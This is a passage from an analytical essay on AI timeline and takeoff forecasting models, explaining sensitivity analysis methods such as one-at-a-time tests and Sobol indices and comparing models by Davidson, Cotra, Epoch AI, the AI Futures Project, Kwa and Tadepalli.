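Davidson's model needs an estimate of the share of research tasks that AI can do, and Crox had to guess it. In his central scenario, AI could automate more than 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and more than 20% by the end of 2026. Relevant data from inside a leading company are now available.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how unevenly the company's coding agents perform. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents finished without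 help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs but in only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

If an agent has the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work, its success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the time horizon. Under this simple assumption, the rise implies that h grew about 1.9-fold in seven months in both groups of tasks. METR's trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, would have given about threefold growth. The gap is only weak evidence of slower progress, because OpenAI's researchers hand over more complex work as the agents improve, which holds the success rate down.

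The 46% describes tasks of a certain length that somebody chose to give to an agent, not the share of research that AI can automate. If such tasks made up a third of the work and agents could do nothing else, the automatable share would be about 15%. Davidson's measure also weights tasks by their economic value in 2020 and counts a task only if automating it would be profitable. OpenAI's figures are compatible with Crox's 20%, and with values well above and below it.

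Finishing more tasks doesn't necessarily speed up research in proportion either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measurements, because research has many possible bottlenecks. The article also reports that the company still describes humans as central to AI development.

### Speed without distance

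A good score on any of these predictions supports a forecaster's view of how fast AI is improving. The date of transformative AI also depends on how much more improvement is needed, which a trend line doesn't show. Todd found benchmark results and revenue well ahead of most forecasts, while AI's effects on GDP and employment were still small, as most forecasters had expected. Transformative AI is by definition a change in measures like GDP and employment, and nobody has established at which benchmark score, if any, it would occur.

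Data on growth can rule out a compute requirement only after developers have passed it. Growing 10.7-fold a year from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, effective compute reached 10²⁸ FLOP, the centre of Cotra's lifetime anchor, in about 2025. No industrial revolution followed, which counts against that anchor, though the anchor allows for some delay. Her other anchors, from 10³² to 10⁴¹ FLOP, all fit the same data. If growth continued at this rate, a developer could reach the lowest of them in about 2029 and the highest in about 2037.

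## Measuring which inputs drive the date

Sensitivity analysis can measure how much each input contributes to the forecast's uncertainty and how much the inputs' effects overlap. Replacing an input shows only how far one new value moves the date, and, as Crox's results showed, the effects of separate replacements don't sum to the effect of making them together. A reviewer can use sensitivity analysis to decide which input needs better data and which ones aren't worth debating.

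An input's leverage is how far the date moves when the input changes by a given amount. Its contribution is the part of the forecast's spread that it causes, which depends on both its leverage and its uncertainty. Even an input with high leverage contributes nothing if its value is known exactly.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to change one input, leave the others at their usual values and record the new date. Suppose the gap D is 12 OOMs with a standard deviation of 3, and growth g is 0.8 OOMs a year with a standard deviation of 0.2. The central forecast is T = 12/0.8, or 15 years. The table shows how the forecast changes when each input moves one standard deviation up or down.

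| Input | Early case | Late case | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 9 OOMs | 15 OOMs | 11.3 to 18.8 |
| Growth | 1.0 OOMs a year | 0.6 OOMs a year | 12 to 20 |

The two inputs matter about equally. A dispute over whether the compute requirement should be ten times larger is a dispute over only 1.25 years, because the change adds one OOM to a gap that closes at 0.8 OOMs a year.

One-at-a-time tests are quick and easy to follow, but they miss interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The larger gap alone adds 3.75 years to the forecast and the slower growth alone adds five, which suggests a forecast of 23.75 years with both changes. The correct figure is 15/0.6, or 25 years, because each extra OOM takes longer to cross when growth is slow.

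The omission gets worse as the number of inputs grows. Sensitivity analysis researchers Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni illustrated this geometrically in 2010. If each input has a range, the possible combinations fill a cube with one dimension per input. A one-at-a-time test starts at the centre and moves along the axes, so it never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With two inputs, that ball (a circle in a square) covers 79% of the combinations. With ten inputs, it covers 0.25%, so the test never comes near most of them.

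### Sampling all the inputs together

A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at random, as the AI 2027 timelines program does, so its results cover combinations that a one-at-a-time test never reaches. For a formula as simple as T = D/g, a first-order approximation gives nearly the same spread without a computer. It treats the curve as a straight line near the central values and adds the variances (squared standard deviations) that the two inputs cause:

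Var(T) ≈ (σ_D/g)² + (D × σ_g/g²)² = 3.75² + 3.75² = 28.1

The standard deviation of T is the square root of this variance, about 5.3 years. Each input contributes half the variance because each has a standard deviation equal to a quarter of its central value. For a ratio, the shares depend only on the inputs' relative uncertainties.

Now suppose the forecaster enters growth as exactly 0.8. The second term disappears, the spread falls to 3.75 years, and all of it comes from the gap. Growth affects the real date as much as before, but a sensitivity analysis can't show the influence of a fixed input. Cotra used single values for the halving times, which Hobbhahn criticised, and this hid their influence in the same way.

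Fixing an input also distorts the probabilities of extreme outcomes more than you would expect from the change in spread. If both inputs follow bell curves, the chance that AI takes more than 25 years to arrive is about 8.5%. Fixing growth cuts that to 0.4%. The chance of arrival within ten years falls much less, from 13% to 9%.

In the same example, the most important input depends on the question. AI arrives within ten years if D − 10g is negative. The gap, D, contributes 9 to the variance of that difference, and growth, g, contributes 10² × 0.2², or 4. AI takes more than 25 years if D − 25g is positive. The gap again contributes 9 to the variance, but growth now contributes 25. Someone preparing for an early arrival should therefore study the requirement first, while someone who wants to know whether AI could take several decades should study growth.

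### Sobol indices

The approximation fails when a model has strong curves, thresholds or feedback loops. Ilya Sobol', a Russian mathematician, developed a method of dividing the variance that works for any such model as long as its inputs are independent. His first-order index for an input X_i is

S_i = Var(E[T | X_i]) / Var(T)

E[T | X_i] is the average forecast among runs that share a value of X_i. The index is high if that average varies a lot with X_i. It equals the share of the forecast's variance that a forecaster could expect to remove by learning X_i exactly while the other inputs stayed uncertain.

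An input can have a first-order index of zero and still matter through its interactions. Saltelli and Toshimitsu Homma therefore proposed a total index in 1996:

S_Ti = E[Var(T | X_~i)] / Var(T)

X_~i means every input except X_i. The total index for X_i is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew all the other inputs. It includes X_i's own effect and all its interactions with other inputs.

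An input with a high first-order index is worth measuring better. The forecaster can safely fix an input at any value in its range if its total index is close to zero, but a low first-order index alone does not justify this.

With independent inputs, the first-order indices sum to one if there are no interactions and to less than one if there are. If growth in the worked example follows a lognormal distribution, which keeps it above zero, each input has a first-order index of 0.485 and a total index of 0.515, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 3% of the variance. Doubling both standard deviations raises the interaction to 11%, so an approximation that works for modest uncertainty is less accurate for the very wide ranges that AI forecasters use.

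Analysts usually estimate the indices with a "pick-freeze" design. They run the model on a random set of inputs, then run it again with one input frozen and all the others redrawn. The frozen input's first-order index is the correlation between the paired results. To get its total index, they redraw only that input and freeze the rest, then divide half the average squared difference between the paired results by the variance of the results. An efficient version by Saltelli and colleagues needs N × (k + 2) runs for k inputs and a sample size of N. A model with 33 inputs and a sample of 1,000 would need 35,000 runs, which is practical for most of the forecasting models discussed here.

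When inputs are correlated, an analyst can no longer read their indices as separate shares of the variance. Suppose a low requirement tends to go with fast growth, with a correlation of −0.5 between D and g. The spread of the worked forecast rises from 5.3 to 6.5 years, because values that bring the date forward now tend to occur together, as do values that delay it. An analyst who ignores the correlation therefore gets the wrong spread. By the straight-line approximation, each input has a first-order index of 0.75 and a total index of 0.25. The first-order indices add up to more than one because learning either input also reveals something about the other.

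### Davidson's ranking

For the takeoff model, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, reported a one-at-a-time test. He moved each input from a conservative value to an aggressive one, kept the others fixed, and ranked the inputs by their effect on the length of takeoff:

1. The compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks.
2. The effective-compute gap between 20% and 100% of those tasks.
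3. How much research effort goes to waste when more people work in parallel.
4. How much software improves for a given increase in research.
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy.
6. How far the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research.
7. How much training compute developers can save by letting AI think for longer.

Epoch AI, which programmed the model, calls this test "superficial" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. David Schneider-Joseph, one of Davidson's reviewers, explained in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that an input's effect at the default settings can differ from its effect at other settings, so the ranking may not hold for someone who would set the remaining inputs differently. He asked for the average effect of each input over all values of the others, the same average for pairs of inputs, and the correlation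 between each input and the simulation results.

The ranking also applies only to the length of takeoff, and some inputs have the opposite effect on the arrival date. If the requirement for full automation is held fixed, a wider effective-compute gap lengthens takeoff but brings full automation sooner. AI that can do 20% of tasks then needs less compute, so it arrives earlier and starts speeding up research earlier. The gap that Davidson's test labels "aggressive" is therefore a conservative choice for forecasting the date.

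Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations in which all the inputs varied. The median date for full automation of cognitive work was 2043, with a 10% chance of 2029 or earlier and about an 11% chance that it would not happen this century. Takeoff took a median of 2.9 years and lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years in the middle 80% of runs. With every input at Davidson's best guess, takeoff took five years, so the one-at-a-time test started from a longer takeoff than the simulated median.

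Part of that difference comes from Davidson's filter, which discarded and redrew any combination implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This removed many combinations of a low requirement and a wide gap, and lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. Davidson also assumed several correlations, including one between low requirements and fast-growing investment. He later thought he had made them too strong, which would exaggerate the extremes. Repeating the simulations without the filter and with weaker correlations would show how much of the spread these choices cause.

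He repeated the simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. The median date moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. The date moved by about two years for each order of magnitude in the requirement, so even the top-ranked input changes the date much less than a reader might expect from the size of the numbers.

### Results that run the wrong way

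In Davidson's model, the "wake-up" is the moment when AI can automate 6% of tasks and investors respond with much more money. A critic raised the compute needed to automate the hardest tasks a thousandfold but left the requirement for the easiest 20% unchanged. This should not have affected the wake-up, but the change brought it forward by about two and a half years.

The critic found the cause in the code, which calculates the requirements for easier tasks from the requirement for all tasks and the width of the gap. It takes the seventh root of the gap and divides the requirement for all tasks by different powers of that root. The table shows the results as powers of ten.

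| Share of tasks automated | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35.0 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 |

Raising the compute needed to automate the hardest tasks spreads the other requirements further from the 20% requirement, which stays fixed, so the easiest tasks need less than a tenth as much compute as before. The wake-up can come earlier even when both the 20% and the 100% requirements rise.

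The critic then rewrote this part of the code so that the requirements below 20% depended only on the 20% level. With this version, the same change of opinion did not move the wake-up date, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of about 8.6. The critic did not argue that the new version was better. Davidson replied that if tasks lie close together in difficulty above the 20% mark, they probably do below it too. That is a reasonable argument for linking the two ranges somehow, but not for this particular formula, and Davidson himself thought the distance from 1% to 20% was at least roughly as large as that from 20% to 100%.

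The critic also objected to the general lesson that a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. That lesson holds when only the gap changes, but whatever makes takeoff slow in reality might also make human labour harder to replace and longer thinking by AI too expensive to be useful. When the critic widened the gap and made those two changes as well, keeping the requirement for full automation fixed, takeoff became slower and full automation came later. The lesson came from varying one input at a time, and it failed when several inputs changed together, as they plausibly would.

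No choice of ranges would have exposed the problem with the scaling formula, because the formula is a structural assumption that every run shared. Another structural assumption is that better software helps equally at every scale, but the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with compute. Schneider-Joseph extrapolated that pattern from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP and calculated that the model could understate the gain from a single architecture change by a factor of about 150. Correcting an error of that size in the worked example would shorten the gap by 2.2 OOMs and the wait by 2.7 years.

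Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* discusses evidence from chess on whether software improvements help more at larger scales of computation. To match a 1998 program, a 2021 program needed about 100 times less computation at a small scale and 500 times less at a scale a hundred times larger. But the newer program's lead in playing strength was slightly smaller at the larger scale, and Davidson considered the evidence ambiguous.

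### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's current model has 33 inputs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that only some of their values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The developers have published what they call a basic sensitivity analysis, and they say the five main sliders on the model's website control the inputs with the largest effects.

Thomas Kwa identified one input with an extreme effect on the forecast in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The input sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, and changing it can move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. One user who made every doubling equally hard got 2042. How much the input adds to the forecast's uncertainty also depends on how likely the extreme values are, which the 21-year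 range doesn't show. Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate the input well, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

He built a model with eight parameters that doesn't use the time horizon. For each input, he tried a series of values, drew the other inputs at random each time and recorded the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development. This is close to what Schneider-Joseph had requested for Davidson's model, since it averages over the other inputs instead of holding them fixed.

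Two inputs delayed the date most. One is β, which describes how quickly software improvements become harder to find. Kwa gave it a range of 0.3 to 1, and the median date was still 2034 when β was 0.9. The other is how much effective compute has to grow for AI to automate more of the research. The median passed 2036 only when effective compute had to grow more than 37-fold to go from 50% to 73% automation. The split between labour and compute in producing research had little effect, because both grow quickly in the model and either can drive progress.

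Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on its exact dates. He called the measurement of algorithmic progress one of the two main uncertainties in timelines, but set the current rate of progress at a single value, fivefold a year. Staff and computing power also grow along one fixed path, which slows after 2029. His finding that the remaining inputs have modest effects therefore doesn't show how much the date depends on algorithmic progress, staff or computing power.

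Changes to the equations have moved the AI Futures Project's forecast more than new data have. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes most of the three-to-five-year delay in its forecast for automated coding to better modeling of how AI speeds up research. Lifland then set his own median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. The model has no input for either that he could have given a wider range.

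### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli provides the most complete published example of variance-based analysis in this field. He studies self-sustaining acceleration with computing power and human researchers held fixed, which he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. His analysis produces a yes or no rather than a date.

In his model, AI can help research through capability, which is the share of AI research tasks it can do, and efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of computing power over more tasks, so the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

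The mathematics starts with a level of AI technology, A, which grows at the rate

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. As in Kwa's model, β represents ideas getting harder to find. A rise of 1% in A raises efficiency by η% and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. Finally, σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another, and is below one. An explosion occurs only if both of these returns exceed one:

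r_E = λη/β (efficiency)

r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) (capability)

Nobody can observe A, so Tadepalli rewrote the returns in terms of growth rates that people have estimated:

r_E = g_ν/g_R

r_C = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_ν is the growth of efficiency, g_R the growth of research inputs, g_h the growth of the time horizon, and s the share of time-horizon growth that comes from software. k describes how much of research consists of long tasks. At his baseline of k = 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

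With baseline inputs, r_E is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Doubling the total research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two needed to keep progress accelerating. r_C is 3.45, so capability is much further above the threshold.

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The table gives the inputs and their first-order Sobol indices. Growth rates are in natural logarithms, so 0.69 means doubling each year.

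| Input | Baseline | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 0.45 |
| Growth of research inputs | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 0.11 |
| Distribution of task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 0.02 |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 0.02 |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.01 |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0.00 |
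| All inputs except efficiency growth, learned together | | | 0.24 |

Learning the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs instead would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs. The table leaves out the total index of efficiency growth, which is 0.76 because 76% of the variance would remain after learning the other five inputs.

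The thresholds cause these interactions, and a one-at-a-time test would have missed some of them. Starting from the baseline, lowering k to the bottom of its range reduces r_C from 3.45 to about 1.4, and lowering σ to zero has almost the same effect. Neither change alone prevents an explosion, but together they bring r_C down to about 0.5, well below the threshold. Capability falls short in 15% of the random draws, yet a reviewer who varied one input at a time might conclude that it doesn't matter, because the other two inputs that affect only capability can't prevent an explosion alone either.

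The low indices for the capability inputs also depend on how little is known about efficiency. In the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth, the efficiency condition always holds, because even the lowest of those rates is above the top of the range for research inputs. An explosion occurs in 85% of these draws, and every failure is due to capability. If better data showed that efficiency was growing this fast, the inputs that now score 0.02 or less would account for most of the remaining uncertainty. The analyst can use the ranking of inputs to choose what to measure next, but has to repeat it after each important measurement.

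The range for efficiency growth deserves the closest check because it produces the main result. Tadepalli averaged four estimates, giving half the weight to the one based on prices and a sixth to each of the others. He also averaged their stated uncertainties but left out the disagreement between the estimates. As a result, the slowest estimate, 0.09, lies far outside the range of 0.42 to 2.02, even though it has a sixth of the weight.

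How the four sources are pooled matters less than whether the slowest one is included. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of Tadepalli's draws. Picking one source at random for each draw would raise that to about 57%, and dropping the slowest source would raise it to about 69%. A reviewer should therefore spend time on whether the slowest source measures the right quantity, not on the pooling method.

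Tadepalli doesn't treat 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and some come from different periods. He concludes more firmly that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since it has the lower return in 80% of draws, and suggests that regulators who want to slow AI progress prioritize slowing efficiency improvements. At the baseline, cutting efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion in the model. That advice depends on the model's narrow definition of computing power, which counts only the computation that runs AI researchers and leaves out the experiments they would need to run. Tadepalli calls experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, but they have no index because they are not in the model.

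### A checklist for published analyses

An analysis that fails the second or fourth check below cannot support a claim that an input doesn't matter. Failing any of the other checks weakens a ranking of inputs but doesn't necessarily overturn it.

1. Check that the output is the one the decision needs. A ranking for the length of takeoff doesn't apply to the arrival date. If AI never arrives in some runs, the variance of the date is meaningless, and the analyst should use the probability of arrival by a stated year.
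2. List every input the modeller fixed, including growth paths, and ask for a reason. Give each doubtful one a range and run the analysis again.
3. Find out where each range comes from. Halve and double the ranges that rest on judgement, and see whether the same inputs stay at the top.
4. Confirm that the analyst varied all the inputs together at least once, and that the default values lie near the middle of the simulated results.
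5. Look for both first-order and total indices, with their sampling errors. If the first-order indices add up to much less than one, ask which inputs interact.
6. Ask which inputs the analyst treated as correlated and why. Compare the results with a run in which all of them are independent.
7. Find the caps, thresholds and filters in the code, and count how many runs each of them affects.
8. Check the direction of every large effect. If making a task harder brings an earlier milestone forward, the modeller should be able to explain why in terms of the world, not the code.
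9. Replace at least one influential equation with a plausible alternative. If that moves the date more than any input does, the ranking of inputs is not the main result.
10. Obtain the code and the sampled runs, so that someone with different ranges can repeat the analysis.

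## Comparing models built on different assumptions

Every run of a sensitivity analysis uses the same equations, so the spread of results doesn't show whether an equation is wrong. To test an equation, a reviewer has to replace it with another, and other people's models are the easiest source of alternatives.

A model's prediction about whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips can depend heavily on one equation. Most models of this process, like Tadepalli's, use a growth equation associated with the economist Charles Jones. In this equation, if AI does the research, progress accelerates when the return to research (the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research inputs) is above one.

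*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates based on an AI company, with growth rates of 1.1 for software, 0.85 for researchers and 1.3 for computing power. If researchers are the only research input, the return (software growth divided by input growth) is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. This is above 1, so progress accelerates. If computing power instead makes up two-thirds of the input, inputs grow at 1.15 and the return is 0.96. With a fixed number of chips, AI can multiply only the researchers' third, so the effective return is about 0.32 and progress slows. Both calculations use the same data and differ only in what they assume about research inputs. Under the second assumption, software growth would have to be about three times the estimate for progress to accelerate.

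One of the three premises behind comparing models is that the right structure is uncertain, as it clearly is here. Tadepalli objects that the usual form of the Jones equation adds up research labour as if it were all of one kind. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, but most of the models he cites treat labour this way.

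The next premise is that a model's structure changes its forecast enough to matter. It did in the example above, but it doesn't always. Kwa's METR model is far simpler than the AI Futures Model, yet it still forecasts near-complete automation of AI research in 2032.

Comparing two models shows which difference between them caused their forecasts to diverge only if someone designs the comparison to isolate that difference. Cotra's forecast of 2052 and the AI 2027 team's forecast of 2027 are for different events and use different equations and data, so the 25-year gap doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

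### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a way to estimate the compute requirement without reference to brains. It assumes that an AI can do a job if nobody can tell its work from an expert's. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gives the example of a software project that could equally have come from an expert programmer or an AI.

The Chinchilla scaling law makes this measurable. In that law, L is a language model's prediction error and E is the part that no model can remove, because human text is partly unpredictable. The difference between them is also the average evidence, per token, that a perfect judge gains about whether a text came from a person or from the model. The judge therefore needs roughly

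tokens = ln(odds) / (L − E)

to reach a given level of confidence. If L − E is 0.01 and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, the answer is 4.6/0.01, or 460 tokens. The forecaster chooses a length that represents demanding work, such as a scientific paper, and calculates how small L − E must be for the judge to fail at that length. The scaling law then gives the training compute, and trends in spending, hardware and algorithms give the year. Human judges are worse than perfect ones, so the forecaster can also reduce the requirement to allow for that.

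Sempere notes that passing this test is sufficient but not necessary, since an AI could write excellent software in a recognisably inhuman style. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the compute required, as long as performance keeps following the scaling law.

The bound depends heavily on the scaling law's constants. Making the text ten times longer raises the compute requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude with the constants DeepMind published, but by 5.6 with those that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted in 2024. An error in a curve fit taken from another paper can thus change the requirement by almost a factor of ten for each tenfold increase in length.

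### GATE

Cotra and the Direct Approach both project spending on AI from past trends. *GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, describes a model that calculates this spending instead. In the model, an imaginary planner decides each year how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital, so as to maximise the present value of all future consumption.

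The model has three linked parts. The first converts investment into effective compute. Research improves hardware and software, with diminishing returns. Building capacity quickly costs extra. Hardware improvements apply only to newly installed chips, while software improvements also apply to every chip already running. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought this distinction was critical and had not seen it in earlier work.

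The second part converts effective compute into automation. The compute used to train AI and the compute used to run it together determine which tasks it can do. The compute available for running it also determines how many "digital workers" do those tasks. The third part combines these workers with people, capital and fixed resources such as land to produce output. The planner reinvests some of that output in AI.

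Epoch AI's announcement of its model, *GATE* (2025), reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world GDP, about fifty times its level at the time. In the model, economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3% a year. Even with cautious inputs, the world can obtain enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. This last result depends partly on the assumption that every task becomes automatable with enough compute and innovation.

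With the default inputs, the planner immediately assigns 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and attributes it partly to the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. The planner also foresees returns perfectly unless the user turns on the uncertainty option, which reduces investment. Epoch AI therefore recommends reading the results as a description of likely dynamics, not as precise predictions. The AI Futures Project nevertheless reports that the model predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034 when run with its median inputs.

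Golub's main reservation was that the model uses a single fixed number for how well AI and human work substitute for each other. AI that now does routine tasks for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them. He thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if that number changed over time. He still recommended publication and could imagine the work appearing in a leading economics journal.

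Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent about three hours on his review, was much more critical. He thought the team had made "fatal assumptions" about the hardest questions in takeoff, which amounted to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. He found the 95th-percentile scenario on the website much less aggressive than his median forecast. He suspected that no inputs would reproduce his view, but he wasn't sure, partly because he had trouble using the website. Varying all of the model's parameters (over forty, according to Epoch AI) would never reveal that kind of disagreement.

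Sceptics of the *AI 2027* forecasts told Lifland that the basic assumptions, such as a software-driven intelligence explosion, determined the result before anyone chose parameter values. He replied that he sympathised with people who reject a whole framework, because he felt the same to some extent about GATE. But he denied that his own model assumed an explosion, pointing out that more than 10% of its runs had not reached superintelligence by 2100. His group later added that GATE's developers had never claimed it was good at modelling what follows the full automation of AI research.

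Epoch AI researchers Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary jobs, partly because research and development had contributed only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity. This is a good reason to model the whole economy, but it doesn't answer Lifland and Greenblatt, because automated research could produce little of that value and still determine when transformative AI arrives.

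### The AI Futures Model

The first milestone in the AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, is the automated coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones are a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers redundant too, and superintelligence.

The original version estimates the compute requirement for an automated coder by extending METR's time-horizon trend to a length the forecaster chooses, then calculating how much effective compute would correspond to that length if AI gave researchers no help. The model uses the time horizon for nothing else. The developers acknowledge that another method, such as biological anchors, could supply the requirement instead.

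The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and reaches 100% at the requirement. Until then, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. The model combines human and AI coding with the computing power available for experiments to calculate how many experiments the company can complete. It multiplies this by research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments:

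research effort = taste × experiments completed

dS/dt = research effort × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, and β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Multiplying S by training compute gives effective compute, which determines the next round of automation and taste. The developers assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, and that AI taste keeps improving beyond the human range.

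Once coding is fully automated, more coders add little because computing power limits experiments, so the speed of takeoff depends mainly on research taste. With Lifland's central inputs, taste alone is not enough for an explosion, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of his runs, the doublings get shorter. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 results gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

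### The models side by side

The table compares seven models. Its last column gives the main published answer and when it appeared.

| Model | Event forecast | Link from compute to ability | Feedback from AI research | Can compute replace researchers? | Main data | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors | A developer can afford to train transformative AI | Brain and evolution estimates | None | Not modelled | Neuroscience; trends in spending, hardware and image recognition | Median 2052 (2020) |
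| Davidson's takeoff model | AI can do all cognitive tasks | A requirement based on the anchors, with lower thresholds for easier tasks | Better software and chips | Task by task; remaining tasks hold back the rest | Cotra's anchors; economic studies of research | Median 2043 (2023) |
| Direct Approach | AI work is indistinguishable from an expert's | Scaling law for prediction error | None | Not modelled | Chinchilla experiments; Epoch AI's trends | Median in the 2030s (2023) |
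| GATE | A growing share of all economic tasks is automated | Training and running compute determine the share | Through output reinvested in research | Task by task, with a fixed degree of substitution | Epoch AI's trends; growth economics | Most tasks within two decades (2025) |
| AI 2027 timelines model | Superhuman coder | None; extends time horizons or benchmark scores over time | An assumed speedup that rises towards the target | Compute for experiments not modelled | METR; RE-Bench; judgement | August 2027 or December 2028, by method (April 2025) |
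| AI Futures Model | Automated coder, then superhuman researcher and superintelligence | Time horizon and, since August 2026, coding speedup or revenue | Coding and research taste | Partly; experiments still need compute | METR; Epoch AI; company surveys; judgement | Coder in late 2030 with Lifland's inputs (December 2025) |
| Tadepalli's model | Self-sustaining acceleration with fixed compute and staff | Time horizon determines the share of research tasks | Capability and efficiency | On automated tasks only | METR; published efficiency estimates | Occurs in 49% of draws; no date (October 2026) |

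The seven answers are about at least six different events, so ranking the dates from early to late would be misleading. The columns on feedback and on replacing researchers are more informative, because they show where the models rest on incompatible assumptions about the same process.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra labour is useless without extra compute. At one, increasing either input alone can raise output without limit, although each gain is smaller than the last. The table assumes that labour and compute start out equally important, and that AI then multiplies research labour while compute stays fixed. It shows how much research output rises under four elasticities that appear in these models.

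| Elasticity | Where the value comes from | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kwa, labour and compute | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.87 | AI Futures Model, labour and experiment compute | 2.9 | 6.7 | 88 |
| 0.61 | Tadepalli, between research tasks | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.33 | AI Futures Model, between coding tasks | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The lower two values describe substitution between tasks, so applying them to labour and compute is an experiment that doesn't represent those models. It shows which disagreements about elasticity affect the results. Lifland rejected an elasticity of one because it implies that infinite compute would produce infinite progress. Kwa replied that the ratio of labour to compute changes only ten- to a hundredfold in the relevant period, so the choice makes little difference. The first two rows support Kwa, but if the true value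 were 0.61, most of the speedup in both models would disappear.

### One team, two structures

The AI Futures Project's change of model is the best-documented case of a new model structure changing a forecast, because the same people built both versions and itemised the difference. They compared the dates the two versions gave for a superhuman coder, even though their headline milestone had become the automated coder, which doesn't have to be as efficient. Comparing the two headline dates would have hidden part of the change.

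With central inputs, the old time-horizon method gave January 2027 if doublings get faster and September 2028 if they don't. The new model gave December 2031, about five years later than the first date and three and a quarter years later than the second.

| Change | Approximate delay | Type |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years | Equations, including a corrected bug |
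| Experiments require computing power | 1 year | Equations |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year | Inputs |
| New estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year | Inputs |

New equations therefore account for about three of the five years. The largest item comes partly from allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and partly from giving less credit to AI of intermediate ability. The bug caused about half of the old model's excess credit, and a generous choice of curve caused the rest. As with Crox's changes to Davidson's inputs, the exact division would depend on the order in which the changes are made.

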